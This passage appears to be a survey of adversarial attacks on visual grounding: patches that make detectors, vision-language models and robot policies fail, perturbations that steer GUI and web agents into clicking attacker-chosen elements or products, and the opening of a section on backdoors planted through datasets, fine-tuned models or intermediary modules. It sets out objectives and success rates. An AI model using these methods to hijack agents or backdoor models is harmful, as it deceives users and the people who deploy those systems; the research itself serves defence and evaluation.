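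Liang and colleagues tested how an adversarial patch worn by a person affects six detectors and five vision-language models. The vision-language models have at most about 3 billion parameters, so they are small enough to run on a device in a vehicle or robot. The team trained one patch per model, with white-box access, on 1,324 photographs of single people. Each patch is a square half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. For the vision-language models, the patch was trained to lower the probability of the token that begins a bounding box. Other terms in the training objective favoured printable colours and smooth patterns, but the team added all the patches to the images digitally and did not print any.

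A square on someone's chest can spoil a box simply by covering part of the body. To separate this from the effect of the pattern, Liang and colleagues first pasted in a plain grey square, and kept only the set $G$ of images in which the model still found the person. Their conditional attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the adversarial patch brings the IoU below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They also recorded whether the model returned no box, a box on the patch or a box somewhere else. These are some of the results on 331 held-out images:

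| Model | Type | Failures | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Grounding DINO (base) | Text-guided detector | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
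| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 start a location with a special token and produce no box without it. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text, so they nearly always produce a box, but it is sometimes wrong. When a box is missing, the planner can at least detect that something has failed.

The attack's design may largely explain the low failure rates of those three models. The attack tried to suppress the box, an approach suited to models with a special opening token, and did not try to move the coordinates. An attack designed to move the box could do much better against them. The wording of the query also matters. MiniCPM-V's failure rate was 9.2% with the prompt used in training and 42.7% with an equivalent prompt.

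The type of failure also changed with the images. On street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, InternVL3 returned no box in only 4.6% of cases and a box elsewhere in 29.5%. These rates are based on the 305 of 999 scenes that passed the grey-square test, because the model located the person in just 27.6% of the scenes even without a patch.

If a car estimates distance from the size of the predicted box, a box on the patch can be worse than one in an empty part of the scene. For example, a patch 30 pixels tall on a pedestrian 180 pixels tall is a sixth of the person's height, so a program that treated the patch as the whole person would place someone 10 metres away at 60 metres.

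### Changing the instruction or the image

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on OpenVLA, to compare changes to the instruction, to the image and to both at once. All tests ran in the LIBERO simulator with five trials per task, and the score was the share of trials in which the robot failed.

Some changes to the instruction directly target grounding. A gradient-based search finds the word that most affects the action and replaces it, for example changing "the black bowl" to a vague reference such as "the one", or "left-most" to "on the left". Simpler attacks append random code to the instruction or add noise to the image. One kind of patch resembles a small object on the table, and the other is attached to the robot's arm.

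Yan and colleagues give no failure rates for clean runs. The first row of this table therefore comes from Lu and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA, and the comparison is only approximate:

| Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 12% | 21% | 46% |
| Vague words for objects | 50% | 83% | 88% | 75% |
| Looser spatial words | 40% | 43% | 37% | 50% |
| Random code after the instruction | 69% | 77% | 100% | 83% |
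| Gaussian noise | 21% | 87% | 19% | 67% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 76% | 97% | 83% | 83% |
| Patch resembling an object | 64% | 67% | 78% | 95% |
| Patch on the arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Several results, such as those for Gaussian noise on Spatial and Goal and for looser spatial words on Long, are close to OpenVLA's results without any attack. The true baseline failure rate on Long was probably even higher, because Yan and colleagues stopped every run after 200 steps, while Wang and colleagues allowed 520 for the same suite.

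The word changes are also hard to interpret as attacks. If several objects are on the table and the instruction asks for "the one", a person might pick up the wrong one too. Changing "red" to "blue" asks for something different, so a robot that follows the new instruction has not made a mistake. The patch on the arm is much stronger evidence, because the instruction stayed the same and the robot failed every time. However, the patch required white-box access, and an attacker would have to attach it to the robot.

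The attacks on both inputs at once try to break the correspondence between words and places. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the vector for image patch $i$, $\mathbf{w}_j$ the vector for word $j$, and a prime marks the altered version, they maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}'_j)\big| .$$

This loss doesn't include the robot's actions, yet the robot failed in at least 90% of trials in every setting. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this correspondence is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. Their results support the claim that it is sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary can't be right as stated, since a robot can also fail because its grip slips.

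### Patches that work on other models

An attacker rarely has the weights of the model in someone else's robot. Lu and colleagues therefore used OpenVLA to make patches, then tested them on models they treated as unknown. Each patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of its area, and the same pattern has to work for all tasks and positions.

Their main objective pushes OpenVLA's image features as far as possible from those of the clean image. They argue that this should carry over because different models represent images in similar ways. Suppose a matrix $A$ converts the features of one model into those of another, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in how it predicts a change. If the patch changes the first model's features by $\Delta z$, the change $\Delta g$ in the second satisfies

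$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon .$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales a change in any direction. If this factor isn't close to zero and the error is small, a large change in one model forces a change in the other. In their measurements, such a matrix accounted for about 65% of the variation in the second model's features. That suggests the models are similar but leaves room for a large error, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

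Two further terms concern grounding. One draws the attention of important words in the instruction to the patch. The other makes the patch's features resemble those of phrases such as "pick up" or "left" and differ from those of the actual instruction. Lu and colleagues report these success rates in LIBERO:

| Model under attack | No patch | Patch made on simulated images | Patch made on real images |
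|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA itself | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The last column is labelled "physical" in the original, which refers to the model and recordings used to make the patch, but these tests also ran in the simulator. Lu and colleagues ran repeated trials of three tasks on a real robot, and it failed each time. These trials show that a printed patch can work, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it does.

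OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, so its vulnerability to the patch is not very surprising. The patch had little effect on π0, which differs in architecture and training data.

The terms aimed at grounding seem to have contributed little to the attack. When a patch made on real images was tested against the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, the robot's success rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5% without the attention term and to 63.5% without the term for misleading phrases. Each average comes from 400 trials, so chance alone could produce differences that small. Without the objective on image features, the success rate rose to 85.75%. The patch therefore appears to work mostly by disturbing the image features in general, with little sign that it directs the robot to a false location.

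### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

Liu and colleagues came closer to an attack on a particular object. Their 25 × 25 cm patch lies under an object, as a placemat would. They made it using FastWAM, another model that predicts how a scene will change, by pushing the vectors from which the model computes its actions away from their clean values. They then tested the patch unchanged on four other models.

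They also tried a patch with a random pattern, and placed the optimised patch at three fixed spots on the table. These are the average success rates in LIBERO for one of their two versions, with 400 trials for each figure:

| Model | No patch | Random patch under object | Optimised patch, worst fixed spot | Optimised patch under object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 73.3% | 32.5% |
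| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.8% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 50.5% | 26.0% |

A patch's position matters about as much as its pattern. For FastWAM, a random patch under the right object did more damage than the optimised patch elsewhere on the table. A study that only compares results with and without a patch would attribute all of the damage to the adversarial pattern.

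π0 turned out to be far from immune. When Liu and colleagues adapted Lu and colleagues' method to FastWAM and put the patch under the object, π0's success fell to 49%. The earlier, much weaker result may therefore have depended on where the patch lay or on which model it came from.

To test whether an attacker can choose which object the attack affects, they used six tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, and put the patch under the second. The robot completed the whole task in 7 of 300 trials with one version of the patch and 10 of 300 with the other. In 87 to 90% of the failures, it still handled the first object correctly. An attacker could apparently disrupt one part of a task without affecting the rest.

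A simpler explanation for some of this selectivity is that one of the two cameras sits on the robot's wrist, so a patch under the second object fills much more of the image once the gripper gets there. The test had no random patch for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern. The attack also can't make the robot pick up a different object chosen by the attacker, which would be equivalent to moving a box from the child in red to the child in white.

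### Choosing what the robot does

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) targeted an action, such as standing still or moving forward, instead of an object. Their patches also look like ordinary pictures. The method starts with a normal image and uses an image generator to alter it in small steps. Each step brings the robot's predicted action closer to the attacker's choice, while the generator keeps the picture natural.

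With white-box access, their patches made OpenVLA fail every task in LIBERO. A second version needs only the predicted actions. It tries many variations of the patch and moves towards those that bring the predicted action closest to the target action. With this patch, OpenVLA failed 86% of tasks, compared with 23.5% without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place. These failure rates don't show how often the robot performed the target action.

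The second version needs about 205,000 queries per patch at the default setting, which is feasible for someone who can send images to the model through a software interface but not for someone who can only hold pictures in front of a robot and watch.

Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. Because they repeated the change within one run, a chance failure is unlikely. But the demonstration covered only one task and gives no success rate.

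### A printed patch on a real arm

Wang and colleagues report the clearest numbers from hardware. Their attacker observes only the beginning of a task, by default the first 40 images, then must choose one patch to use for the rest. The attacker can't change the model but needs access to some of its internals, including its attention maps.

The attack first finds the part of the image that receives most attention from the words of the instruction, and puts the patch there. It then optimises the pattern for two goals. One is to move the attention for each noun, such as "bowl", away from its original place. If the attention for noun $n$ is centred on the point $\mathbf{c}_{n,t}$ in clean image $t$ and on $\mathbf{c}'_{n,t}$ with the patch, the loss is

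$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{t,n}\big\|\mathbf{c}'_{n,t}-\mathbf{c}_{n,t}\big\|^2 .$$

The other goal is to steer the arm in the direction that would make its path up to that point as crooked as possible.

When the full attack had 30 images to learn from, it made OpenVLA fail 81% of the time in LIBERO. Without the noun term, the failure rate averaged about 64%, and without the path term about 67%. Unlike in Lu and colleagues' tests, a term aimed at grounding made a clear difference. However, Kadir and Sonntag's experiments showed that attention is an uncertain guide to what a model relies on, and Wang and colleagues treat it only as a stand-in for grounding. Compressing or blurring the images before the model received them barely reduced the failure rate, to 79% and 80% respectively.

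For the real arm, they printed the patch at 18 by 18 cm and mounted it upright in the workspace, facing the camera. Across 50 trials per condition, the success rate for putting the bottle into the pot fell from 72% to 12%, and for moving the tiger from 58% to 8%.

These drops are far too large to be chance, but the experiment did not include a plain or random sheet of the same size in the same place. In simulation, such controls lowered success by about 5 percentage points in Lu and colleagues' tests of OpenVLA, by 16 in Han and colleagues' tests, and by 33 in Liu and colleagues' tests of FastWAM. An ordinary sheet of paper could therefore account for part of the 50 to 60 points lost on the real arm, though probably not for most of it.

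## Altered images that move the predicted box or click, 2024 to 2026

The patches in the robot studies could make an arm fail, but none made it pick up a different object chosen by the attacker. Researchers have attempted that kind of redirection on photographs and screenshots since 2024. Most assume the attacker has white-box access and can alter every pixel by no more than 16/255. Targeted success rates range from 0.4% to more than 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in how the studies defined success.

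### Three aims for a box

Gao and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, which writes box coordinates as whole numbers in its text. They used RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, and counted a box as a match when its IoU with the intended box was above 0.5. Their three aims are easiest to see using the earlier photograph of a child in red and a child in white.

The first aim is any wrong box for "The kid in red", and they tried two objectives for it. The embedding attack ignores the phrase. If $f$ is the vision encoder, $x$ the original image and $\hat x$ the altered one, it maximises

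$$\|f(\hat x)-f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The text attack works on the answer instead. If the correct box consists of the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_L$ and the phrase is $t$, it minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(b_j\mid b_1,\dots,b_{j-1},\hat x,t).$$

On unaltered images, the model's accuracy averaged 81.2% over eight test sets. The embedding attack cut it to 23.2% and the text attack to 38.9%. (The paper's discussion gives 33.9% for the text attack, which doesn't match the average of the eight results it lists.) Gao and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack works better because it damages the visual information directly. The text attack may also be weaker because it only makes the exact digits of the correct box less likely. MiniGPT-v2 gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 100, so it may write 49 instead of 50, and the box will usually still count as correct.

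The second aim is to make the model return the same box for every query. Gao and colleagues chose a box in the top left corner covering 4% of the image, which could be 128 by 96 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. The attack uses this box's tokens in the sum above and maximises that sum. The model returned the corner box for 61.8% of the phrases, compared with 0.1% on unaltered images.

The third aim is to swap the boxes among the objects in an image, so that "The kid in red" returns the child in white and vice versa. With more than two objects, each phrase gets the next object's box, and the last phrase gets the first object's box. This worked for 30.1% of phrases. On unaltered images, the model already returned the "swapped" box for 8.9% of phrases, probably because it confused similar objects or because their boxes overlapped, so the attack added about 21 percentage points. This score is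 per phrase, so it doesn't show how often all the boxes in an image were swapped.

Gao and colleagues think the swap is harder because its target differs from phrase to phrase, while the corner box is always large and in the same place. The swap would be more useful to a real attacker, because a box around the wrong child would pass a simple check that it contains an object, while a box in an empty corner could fail.

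### Clicks on a screenshot

A year later, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tried the same kinds of objective on three GUI grounding models. SeeClick and UGround output a point, while OS-Atlas outputs a box whose centre becomes the click. The screenshots came from ScreenSpot-v2, and the perturbation budget and number of steps were the same as in the MiniGPT-v2 study. The untargeted attack requires only the vision encoder. The targeted attack raises the probability of coordinates in the top left corner and requires the whole model.

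This corner covers 0.04% of the screen, far less than the one in the earlier study. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, it would measure about 38 by 22 pixels. Zhao, Chen and Wang also repeated the attacks on screenshots reduced to about 200,000 pixels, the input size SeeClick uses. They defined untargeted success as the proportional fall in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as 50% success.

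| Model | Resolution | Accuracy without attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | High | 82.3% | 59.0% | 0.43% |
| UGround | High | 86.8% | 41.3% | 9.85% |
| SeeClick | Low | 52.1% | 72.7% | 76.3% |
| OS-Atlas | Low | 44.9% | 63.4% | 3.7% |
| UGround | Low | 70.2% | 70.9% | 23.3% |

Ordinary noise did much less harm. Blur was the worst of the four kinds tested on OS-Atlas and UGround, lowering OS-Atlas's accuracy by about 5 points.

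The attacks worked better at low resolution, although the attacker then has fewer pixels to alter. A small icon that is already hard to make out may give the model less evidence to counter the perturbation. But resolution can't explain everything, because at the same low resolution the targeted attack hit the corner 76.3% of the time on SeeClick and 3.7% on OS-Atlas. SeeClick is built on Qwen-VL, and the other two models on its successor, Qwen2-VL. Zhao, Chen and Wang also suggest that a box is a harder target than a point, because the model has to write four suitable numbers instead of two.

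SeeClick's own results varied widely too. The attack succeeded on 95.7% of desktop icons but only 35.5% of text elements on phones.

Anyone choosing a model for an agent could have found the high-resolution results reassuring, because an attacker who had full access to the weights and could alter the whole screen almost never got OS-Atlas to click in the chosen place.

### Optimising the click instead of the text

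In August 2026, Ran and Zhao attacked OS-Atlas and UGround again, with the same budget and number of steps. Their attack, MissClick, has objectives based on where the click lands. These are hard to optimize because the model picks the most probable digit at each position in the coordinates, and this choice has no useful gradient.

For the untargeted attack, they replace the chosen digit with the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying each average by its place value gives a soft coordinate,

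$$\tilde c=\sum_{j}a_j\sum_{v=0}^{9}v\,p_j(v),$$

where $p_j(v)$ is the probability of digit $v$ at position $j$, and $a_j$ is 100, 10 or 1. The attack maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the centre of the correct element. In the earlier example of a hundreds digit that should be 5, moving the stray probability of 0.3 from 6 to 9 changes the average digit from 5.3 to 6.2. Unlike cross-entropy, this objective therefore favours the larger mistake.

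The attack computes all the digit probabilities at once by feeding the model a reference answer as if the model had already written it. In the test, the model writes its answer without the reference.

It would seem natural to use the soft coordinate for targeted attacks as well, and pull it towards the chosen place. Ran and Zhao show with an example why this can fail. Suppose the target's hundreds digit is 5, and the model gives probabilities of 0.48 to 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average is

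$$1(0.48)+8(0.16)+9(0.36)=5,$$

so the soft coordinate is exactly right. But the likeliest digit is 1, so the model writes 1 and the click lands about 400 units from the target.

For targeted attacks, MissClick therefore raises the probability of each target digit $t_j$ and gives the larger places more weight:

$$L_T=-\frac{\sum_j a_j\log p_j(t_j)}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

For a single three-digit coordinate, the hundreds digit has 90% of the weight and the ones digit less than 1%.

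Ran and Zhao counted only tasks that the model got right on the unaltered screenshot. This left 1,071 untargeted tasks for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround. The targeted attack needed a second element to aim at, so they picked one at random from those that didn't overlap the correct one, which left 769 and 801 tasks. Half of these target elements fill less than 0.8% of the screen. The table gives the success rates for each objective:

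| Objective | OS-Atlas, untargeted | UGround, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings | 58.5% | 42.2% | n/a | n/a |
| All tokens of the answer | 37.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Soft coordinate | **75.1%** | **72.9%** | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| Digits, equal weights | 43.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 50.7% |
| Digits, weighted by place | 62.7% | 53.9% | **44.9%** | **62.7%** |

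Each aim had a different best objective, and each of these was clearly worse for the other aim. The soft coordinate was best for causing a miss, but on OS-Atlas it was hardly better than the older loss on all tokens for reaching a particular element.

Place value, the idea behind MissClick, contributed less to the targeted gain than restricting the loss to the digits, which produced 70% of the improvement over the all-token loss on OS-Atlas and 75% on UGround. This is easy to explain for OS-Atlas, whose answer repeats the instruction before giving the coordinates, so much of the all-token loss comes from words that have no effect on the click. UGround's answer contains little besides the two numbers, so its large gain is harder to explain. The digit loss also compares the ten digits only with each other instead of with the whole vocabulary, which may help, but the paper doesn't test this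 separately.

On UGround, weighting digits by place raised the share of hundreds digits that matched the target from 62.9% to 76.6%, as intended. The average probability of the correct ones digit fell from 0.53 to 0.30, but an error in that digit rarely matters when the target is a button.

The attack also works on targets that are small or far from the correct element. For the farthest quarter of targets, it succeeded 32.0% of the time on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround. For the smallest quarter, the rates were 46.8% and 59.6%, close to the averages. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, it succeeded on 24.9% of tasks on OS-Atlas and 34.7% on UGround in a smaller sample, more than the all-token loss achieved at 16/255. Every altered screenshot still produced valid coordinates, so an agent would have clicked each time.

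### Weak transfer between related models

An attacker without the target model's weights has to alter the image using another model and rely on the attack transferring. When Ran and Zhao gave UGround the screenshots they had made on OS-Atlas, the targeted attack succeeded 3.4% of the time, and in the other direction it succeeded 8.7% of the time. These rates are low for two models that share Qwen2-VL as a base. The different output formats may partly explain this, since a pattern that makes one model write the left edge of a box has to make the other write the centre of the same element.

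Attacks meant to cause a miss transferred better, at 17.0% from OS-Atlas to UGround and 38.6% from UGround to OS-Atlas. The embedding attack reached only 14.2% from OS-Atlas to UGround but 54.7% from UGround to OS-Atlas, almost as much as when Ran and Zhao made it on OS-Atlas itself. These results suggest that an attacker with a related open model could often disrupt an agent but seldom direct it. Compressing or blurring the altered screenshots also weakens MissClick considerably.

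### One image for many queries

An attacker who has the model's weights may still not know what the user will type. MissClick optimises each screenshot for one instruction, and Ran and Zhao don't test the altered screenshot with other instructions. Gao and colleagues describe their corner box as independent of the phrase, but their published objective contains one phrase at a time, and they report no separate test on phrases left out of the optimisation.

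Research on other outputs suggests that this gap could be large. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered images so that vision-language models would give a fixed reply, such as a refusal to help. With ordinary projected gradient descent, InternVL-2.5 gave the chosen reply 92.8% of the time for the question used in the attack, 34.1% for similar questions, and 3.5% for questions unrelated to the image.

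In the cases that failed, the model's attention had shifted back from the image to the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that disappears only when the image tokens receive at least $r$ times as much attention as the text tokens, on average. If these averages are $\bar A_{\text{img}}$ and $\bar A_{\text{txt}}$, and $\tau$ is a small constant, the penalty for one attention head and one word of the reply is

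$$\max\!\Big(0,\ r-\frac{\bar A_{\text{img}}}{\bar A_{\text{txt}}+\tau}\Big)^2 .$$

They also made the steps smaller as the search went on. With both changes, the three rates became 97.8%, 97.1% and 95.7%.

None of these studies has tried the penalty on coordinates. It should suit an attack that makthe model return one fixed box, because the model doesn't need the phrase for that. It seems much less suitable for a swap, where the model must still distinguish "The kid in red" from "The kid in white" to return the wrong child for each. The attack on referring segmentation in *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* uses a different method for the same goal. It alters both the image and a stand-in for the phrase's internal vector, so that the result depends less on one wording.

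### Giving an object a false identity

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, made the problem of unknown queries broader still, because a user may want a caption one day and a box the next. Their benchmark, CrossVLAD, has 3,000 COCO photographs, each with an object that the attack must turn into something else, such as a bicycle into a motorcycle. A single altered image has to succeed in four tasks:

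- **Captioning:** the caption mentions a motorcycle and no bicycle.
- **Detection:** the model reports a motorcycle where the bicycle is.
- **Region labelling:** given the bicycle's box, the model answers "motorcycle".
- **Localisation:** asked to find a motorcycle, the model returns a box with an IoU above 0.6 with the bicycle's box.

The last task reverses the usual attack on grounding by keeping the box on the object and changing the query. The photographs contain no motorcycle, so the correct answer would be no box, and the attack also targets how a model handles queries that match nothing.

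Their method, CRAFT, finds the image patches that cover the object. It then pushes the patches' vectors towards the text vector for the new category and away from the vectors for all other categories. At 16/255, with white-box access, it had these success rates:

| Model | Localisation | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | 42.6% | 28.6% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| Florence-2 | 64.9% | 47.1% |

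On Florence-2, CRAFT succeeded on all four tasks together about 48% of the time, twice the 24% expected if success on each task were independent. So the attack tends to change an object's identity for every task or for none. When CRAFT used the features of the whole image instead of only the object's own patches, the rate for all four tasks fell to 15.0%.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues also optimised attacks on Florence-2 for one task at a time and tested them on other tasks. The attack optimised for captioning changed the caption in 93.5% of cases but succeeded at localisation in only 29.6%. The attack optimised for localisation succeeded there in 73.6% of cases and changed the caption in 24.4%. The attack optimised for region labelling transferred best, succeeding at localisation in 72.4% of cases, almost as often as the attack designed for localisation. A model's resistance to caption attacks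 is therefore a poor guide to how well its predicted boxes resist attack.

### When the attacker controls only part of the screen

Few attackers can alter every pixel of a screenshot. A seller on a shopping site controls one product picture, and an advertiser controls one banner. Two studies from 2026 match these limits more closely.

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) add visible icons instead of faint noise. A vision-language model is given the screenshot, the instruction and the correct element, then describes up to three decoy icons and where to put them. A program finds the nearest match to each in a collection of real icons and pastes it in. The icons must not cover the correct element or look too much like it. The search tries three proposals per round for up to five rounds, and each round builds on the most promising result so far.

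Yang and colleagues measure separately how often a click misses the correct element and how often it lands on a decoy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust of the nine models in their main comparison, missed on 22.2% of the screenshots and clicked a decoy on 15.3%. With randomly chosen icons, it missed on 3.2%. The comparison is approximate because the random version could use 15 icons in total, while the search could try up to 45. But random icons almost never attracted the click, so the decoys do more than clutter the screen.

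The attack doesn't require access to model weights, and it seems to transfer almost perfectly. Decoys developed against UI-TARS and decoys developed against GUI-Owl worked about equally well on every model, including those two. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models share the same weakness. The result could also mean that feedback from the attacked model contributed little, and that the decoys worked because the designer model was already good at making confusing ones. The attacker does have to know the instruction and the correct element, which a seller usually would not.

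*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to faint noise but confines it to one picture on a web page, such as a product photo. Its attack, WebMirage, targets agents that choose from a list of labelled elements. The attacker has access to the agent's code and weights while making the picture, but can't change the page or the user's request afterwards.

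The main obstacle is that the page keeps changing. If the attacker's product has the label 3 when the attack is made and 7 when the user visits, an image that makes the model answer "3" will sell someone else's product. WebMirage therefore optimises over many rearranged pages. If $k$ is the picture's position, $z$ the other products, $q_k$ the resulting list and $y_k$ the label the attacker's product then has, the change $\delta$ to the picture minimises

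$$\mathbb{E}_{k,z}\big[L(I(\delta,k,z),\,q_k,\,y_k)\big],$$

where $I$ is the rendered page. A second step analyses the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer affect the browser. The loss uses only those, which removes 87.4% of the tokens on average.

Han, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the browser carried out the click on the attacker's item. WebMirage succeeded 85.4 to 96.2% of the time across four agent set-ups, averaging 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. With the SeeAct agent, 86.9% of the tasks ended in the purchase, booking or choice the attacker wanted. Success was lowest on home-service sites, where the thumbnails are small. When the attacker's item was unrelated to the request, the agents chose it at most 3.0% of the time, so the attack would be hard to notice during unrelated tasks.

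These rates were measured on open models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with page layouts that were also used to optimise the attack. They show how badly an open agent can fail against a well-informed attacker, but they are much weaker evidence about a commercial agent whose weights are secret.

### Robust models or weak objectives

MissClick gives the clearest evidence that models appeared robust in 2025 largely because the attacks optimized a poorly chosen objective. With the same models, tasks, budget and number of steps, a better objective raised targeted success from 13.1% to 44.9% on OS-Atlas and from 15.6% to 62.7% on UGround.

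The choice of target mattered as well. Ran and Zhao's repeat of the embedding attack closely matched the original, at 58.5% against 59.0% for OS-Atlas and 42.2% against 41.3% for UGround, so the two studies' set-ups are probably similar. Yet on OS-Atlas, the all-token loss reached its target 13.1% of the time in Ran and Zhao's tests and only 0.43% of the time in Zhao, Chen and Wang's. This is probably because Ran and Zhao aimed at real buttons and links, while Zhao, Chen and Wang aimed at a tiny corner where users rarely have anything to click. Neither study tried MissClick on that corner, so OS-Atlas could still be hard to steer there.

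In WebMirage, Han, Li and colleagues retested earlier attacks, judging each by the click the agent executed, and argue that the attacks' low scores don't show that the agents are robust. The strongest of those attacks had to target one fixed label on pages where the labels change, so it would often fail however weak the model was.

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) report some of the lowest attack success rates in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They followed Gao and colleagues' targeted set-up on ALBEF with RefCOCO+ phrases, and attacks on the undefended model succeeded only 4 to 12% of the time. The perturbation budgets were small (2/255 and 4/255), but doubling the budget hardly helped and in one case lowered the success rate from 6.1% to 4.4%. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a drop suggests that the search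 was not finding the best image. ALBEF also picks from boxes supplied by a detector, so it can't return a target that isn't among them.

Models differ in robustness, but a weak attack can rank them in the wrong order. UGround is much more robust than OS-Atlas under the embedding attack, but the two are nearly equal under the soft-coordinate attack, and OS-Atlas is more robust in targeted attacks. An attack's success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and a later attack objective may raise it.

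### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The targeted results differ in almost everything that affects the number:

| Study | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whole photograph | Box with an IoU above 0.5 with a corner box (4% of the image) | 61.8% |
| Zhao, Chen and Wang | Whole screenshot | Click in a corner (0.04% of the screen) | 0.43 to 76.3% |
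| Ran and Zhao | Whole screenshot | Click on another element (median 0.8% of the screen) | 44.9%, 62.7% |
| Zhao, Jiang and colleagues | Photograph | Box on the object when asked for something else | 42.6 to 64.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Added icons | Click on a decoy in any of up to 15 attempts | 15.3 to 28.2% |
| Han, Li and colleagues | One picture on a page | Browser clicks the attacker's item | 85.4 to 96.2% |

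WebMirage's 91.9% success rate and MissClick's 44.9% are not directly comparable. WebMirage's attacker controls much less of the screen, but its agents choose from a short list of products that all roughly fit the request, while MissClick has to make a model write the coordinates of an element unrelated to the instruction. The photograph study also has a stricter test than the click rule, because its corner box has to match in size as well as position. If any box centred in that corner counted, the success rate would be the same or higher.

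Repeated attempts can also inflate a rate. A model that misses by chance on 2% of altered screenshots will miss at least once in 15 independent attempts about 26% of the time. Yang and colleagues' control with random icons shows that chance plays a much smaller part for Claude, but without such a control, readers can't tell how much chance contributes to a study's reported rate.

Papers also measure untargeted attacks differently. Ran and Zhao count an answer without valid coordinates as a successful attack, and use only tasks that the model got right beforehand. Gao and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after the attack. Their embedding attack cut MiniGPT-v2's accuracy from 81.2% to 23.2%, a proportional fall of 71% by Zhao, Chen and Wang's definition. That is higher than the 59.0% for OS-Atlas, but a box can fail the IoU test and still produce a correct click, so even the converted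 numbers don't show which model is easier to mislead.

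## Backdoors planted in grounding models, 2025 to 2026

With a backdoor, unlike an adversarial image, the attacker does most of the work before deployment. They interfere with the model's training once, then only need to get the trigger into the picture. They don't need to know what the user will type, because the training can teach the model to ignore the query whenever the trigger appears.

### How a backdoor reaches a user's model

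Training a grounding model is expensive. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training OS-Atlas took 17 hours on 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Many agent developers therefore download a finished model or pay a provider for access to one. Their products then depend on a supply chain of datasets, models and companies that the developers don't control.

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several points in this chain. They can add poisoned examples to a public dataset and wait for a developer to train on it. They can also fine-tune an open model and upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face. A company that adapts models for its customers can plant a backdoor in those models.

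An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in a robot without changing its models. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attack systems in which a language model plans the task and a separate grounding model locates the objects. The attacker supplies an extra module that sits between the two. When a trigger object is in view, this module changes the name of the object to locate, so the grounding model works correctly but locates the wrong object.

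### Why one fixed output fits grounding badly

The simplest backdoor teaches a model a single output. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an image, $q$ a query and $\delta$ the trigger, then for every image and query

$$f(x\oplus\delta,\;q)=y^*,$$

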